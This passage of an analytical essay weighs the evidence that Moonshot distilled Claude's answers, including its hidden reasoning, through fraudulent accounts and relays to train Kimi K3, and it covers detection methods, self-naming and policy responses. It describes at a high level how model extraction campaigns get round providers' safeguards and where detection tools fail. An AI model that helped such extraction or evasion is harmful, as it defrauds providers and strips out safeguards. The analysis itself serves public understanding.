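The list of twelve models covers a period ending in mid-2025 but includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The list is even harder to reconcile with the agencies' statement that DeepSeek used the data to train its V3 and R1 models, which it first released in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini, existed by then. The oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025.

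DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions and mistakenly written "mid-2025" instead of "late 2025". With that correction, the list would be plausible.

Moonshot's list also includes odd entries, such as GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, and GPT-3, a 2020 model that would have been of little use for training K3. Lists like these could come from configuration files or request logs, which can list every model a company's software can call. A model's presence in such a file would be poor evidence that the company trained on its answers.

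Associated Press (2026) reported the Chinese government's reply on September 9. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, and threatened "resolute countermeasures". Moonshot did not immediately respond to the AP's request for comment. It doesn't appear to have answered the advisory since, so Xian's post is the closest thing to a public defense by the company.

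### Taking, training and ability

Anthropic's account makes it likely that Moonshot took answers from Claude. Anthropic gives the number of fraudulent accounts and describes what customers' requests contained. These details would be hard to invent, and an auditor with access to the logs could easily check them. OpenAI's separate accusation that people working for Moonshot tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning also supports this conclusion.

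The evidence that Moonshot trained on the answers is weaker. Anthropic writes that Moonshot built software to extract Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges and train its models on it. A company that builds such software probably means to use the results, but Moonshot could have used them for K3, a later model, or experiments it abandoned. For K3 in particular, the public has only the statements of US officials and what it can infer from K3's behavior.

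Nobody has published the comparison needed to test the claim about ability. In an invented example, K3 scores 57 on a test. If it would have scored 55 without Claude's answers, the copying made little difference, but if it would have scored 40, the copying accounts for much of K3's success. Only Moonshot could measure this directly, by repeating the later stages of K3's training without Claude's answers.

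The agencies instead argue from volume, writing that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development and not a supplement. But the number of requests measures effort, and a company can collect millions of answers and get little from them. Anthropic makes the better argument that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It doesn't publish the size of the gains or say which models it tested.

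Some of K3's strengths can't have come from Claude's answers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* describes K3's design based on files that Moonshot published. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a technique from Moonshot's earlier research that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. The other 24 use a more conventional method, almost exactly the same proportion as in the company's earlier Kimi-Linear-48B. Moonshot claims that changes to the design, training and data made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. Claude's answers don't reveal how to build such a network, though K3 could still have learned a great deal from them once Moonshot had built it.

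### A model that gives its name as Claude

AI Productivity's *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a log in which an earlier Kimi model, asked what it was, answered, "I'm Claude." DeepSeek's R1 and some Qwen models have also given other models' names. People often treat such answers as evidence of copying, because a student trained on Claude's answers might well copy the name too.

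But a relay would produce the same answer, since the reply would come from Claude. That explanation looks more plausible now that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of relaying. The customer's software may also be responsible. Coding tools such as Claude Code put hidden instructions before each request, and if those instructions name Claude, another company's model running inside the tool may repeat the name. China-US Focus printed Claude's answer to why Anthropic hadn't sued Moonshot, in which Claude blamed a configuration error of this kind. Claude has no special knowledge of the matter, but the explanation is sensible.

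When a model calls itself Claude, the hardest explanation to exclude is that it learned to do so from public text. Since chatbots became popular, people have posted millions of chatbot answers on forums, in code, in articles and in shared datasets. Developers train new models on web pages, including many where an AI is asked its name and answers "ChatGPT" or "Claude". A new model learns to predict what usually follows that question, so it may give the most common name unless its developer trains it to give its own. ChatGPT has been the most widely used chatbot, so a model that calls itself ChatGPT is probably weaker evidence of copying than one that calls itself Claude.

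Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of models trained on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, as do 20% of models exposed to Claude only through web text. An investigator who began with even odds and then saw a model call itself Claude would raise the probability of copying only to 60%. If the model gave its correct name, that would be no better as evidence of innocence, because a developer can delete every answer containing the word "Claude" before training, or train the model on a few hundred examples with the right name.

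### Style and the public web

K3's style is better evidence than its answers about its own name. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest models attributed nearly every K3 text to Claude, and K3's texts shared some of Claude's traits. This seems to be the closest thing to an independent test of K3 published so far. But it tested authorship, not training, so it can't show whether K3 learned from Fable, Opus or neither.

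Public text could explain some of the resemblance. If the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot averaged 900 tokens, they would total about 20 billion tokens. A web collection of 20 trillion tokens would contain as much of Claude's writing if one token in a thousand came from Claude. The effects would differ, because Claude's writing on the web is mixed with other text, whereas a developer uses collected answers near the end of training, when a few hundred can change a small model's style.

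Ordinary web text is an unconvincing explanation for why K3 writes like Claude. Other laboratories train on much the same web pages, yet Desai and colleagues found few of Claude's distinctive traits in most of the other open models that were mistaken for Claude. Moonshot may instead have downloaded datasets of Claude's answers that its rivals didn't use, or trained K3 on the output of an earlier Kimi that had already picked up the style.

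The reasoning a model writes before its answer would be stronger evidence. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so the web should contain much less of the full reasoning. If K3's reasoning closely resembled the hidden reasoning of recent Claude models, public text would be a poor explanation for the similarity. Anyone can read K3's reasoning by running the model, but only Anthropic can compare it with Claude's, and it has published no such comparison.

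No one appears to have published results from testing K3 with SCOUT or DistillDetect, two methods for finding a model's teacher. DistillDetect would work badly without the teacher's full reasoning. SCOUT needs only answers, so outsiders could try it, but it tends to fail when the candidate teachers include closely related models, as Fable and Opus presumably are. The watermark can't help because Anthropic began marking Claude's text only after K3 came out.

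### Test scores and the speed of catching up

K3's benchmark results are weak evidence of copying. A model trained on another model's outputs should do well where that model does well, but all leading developers train for the same tasks, such as programming and office work, and check their progress on the same benchmarks, so any two strong models are likely to have similar averages. Shared mistakes on particular questions would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Axios warned on release day, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 performs in real work.

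China's rapid progress in AI has made many Americans suspicious. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China's lag behind the leading AI as shrinking from as much as five years to a few months. Distillation would help a follower catch up quickly, but so would published research, larger training runs, better engineering and rented American chips. Followers also benefit from knowing which approaches have worked.

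We can better judge the effect of distillation by seeing what happens when it gets harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that person is right, Zhipu had been depending on answers from other companies' models for at least part of its new model.

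This is one anonymous account of one company, and models often come out late for ordinary reasons. It also doesn't easily apply to Moonshot. According to the same article, Moonshot usually has a major release every six months, and the wait could at least double if it can no longer use computing power abroad. That suggests chips matter a great deal to Moonshot, though it doesn't show that distillation matters little. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times as large.

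### Washington's response

In a White House memorandum on April 23, before K3 existed, Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models, as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he added that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that they can strip out safeguards. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then repeated the warning abroad and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

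After K3's release, US officials threatened investigations and sanctions while trying not to condemn distillation itself. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation. This distinction could let the government punish Moonshot without restricting the open models that many American companies use. China's Commerce Ministry noted that nearly 200 US startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

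Kratsios's distinction is reasonable but hard to apply in public. A student model trained on answers from fraudulent accounts can look exactly like one trained on answers that its developer was allowed to use. A sanction would therefore rest on account records and intelligence that neither the accused company nor the public could examine. This secrecy is a weakness because the advisory has already contained mistakes.

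A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 applies whether or not a company has copied anything. It uses license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The rule could slow Moonshot more than sanctions over K3 would. But it would slow a laboratory that copied nothing just as much, so it gives no company a reason to stop distilling.

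The agencies' advice to "subtly alter" answers to suspected copiers could also harm people who never chose to use the American model. If Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed customers' requests as Anthropic describes, the altered answers would have gone to engineers who believed they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. A programmer might build a product on code that an American company had deliberately made worse. Alterations could be useful as evidence of copying if, like a watermark, they followed a secret pattern that a student model would inherit, and that pattern could be harmless to readers. The agencies, however, recommend alterations to reduce what copiers gain.

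Critics have also accused the American companies of hypocrisy. The Chinese ministry said that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, though it named none. Gordon gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. That model's weights are public, so the case differs from using false accounts to access a model that its owner doesn't offer in China.

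The objection about books is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) reports that authors accused Anthropic of downloading their works in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models, and that Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Anthropic's past conduct has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied Claude, but it weakens any argument that training on other people's work without permission is always theft, since Anthropic would have committed theft too. Anthropic's complaints about false identities and stolen payment cards are stronger, because using them would be wrong even if K3 had learned nothing from Claude.
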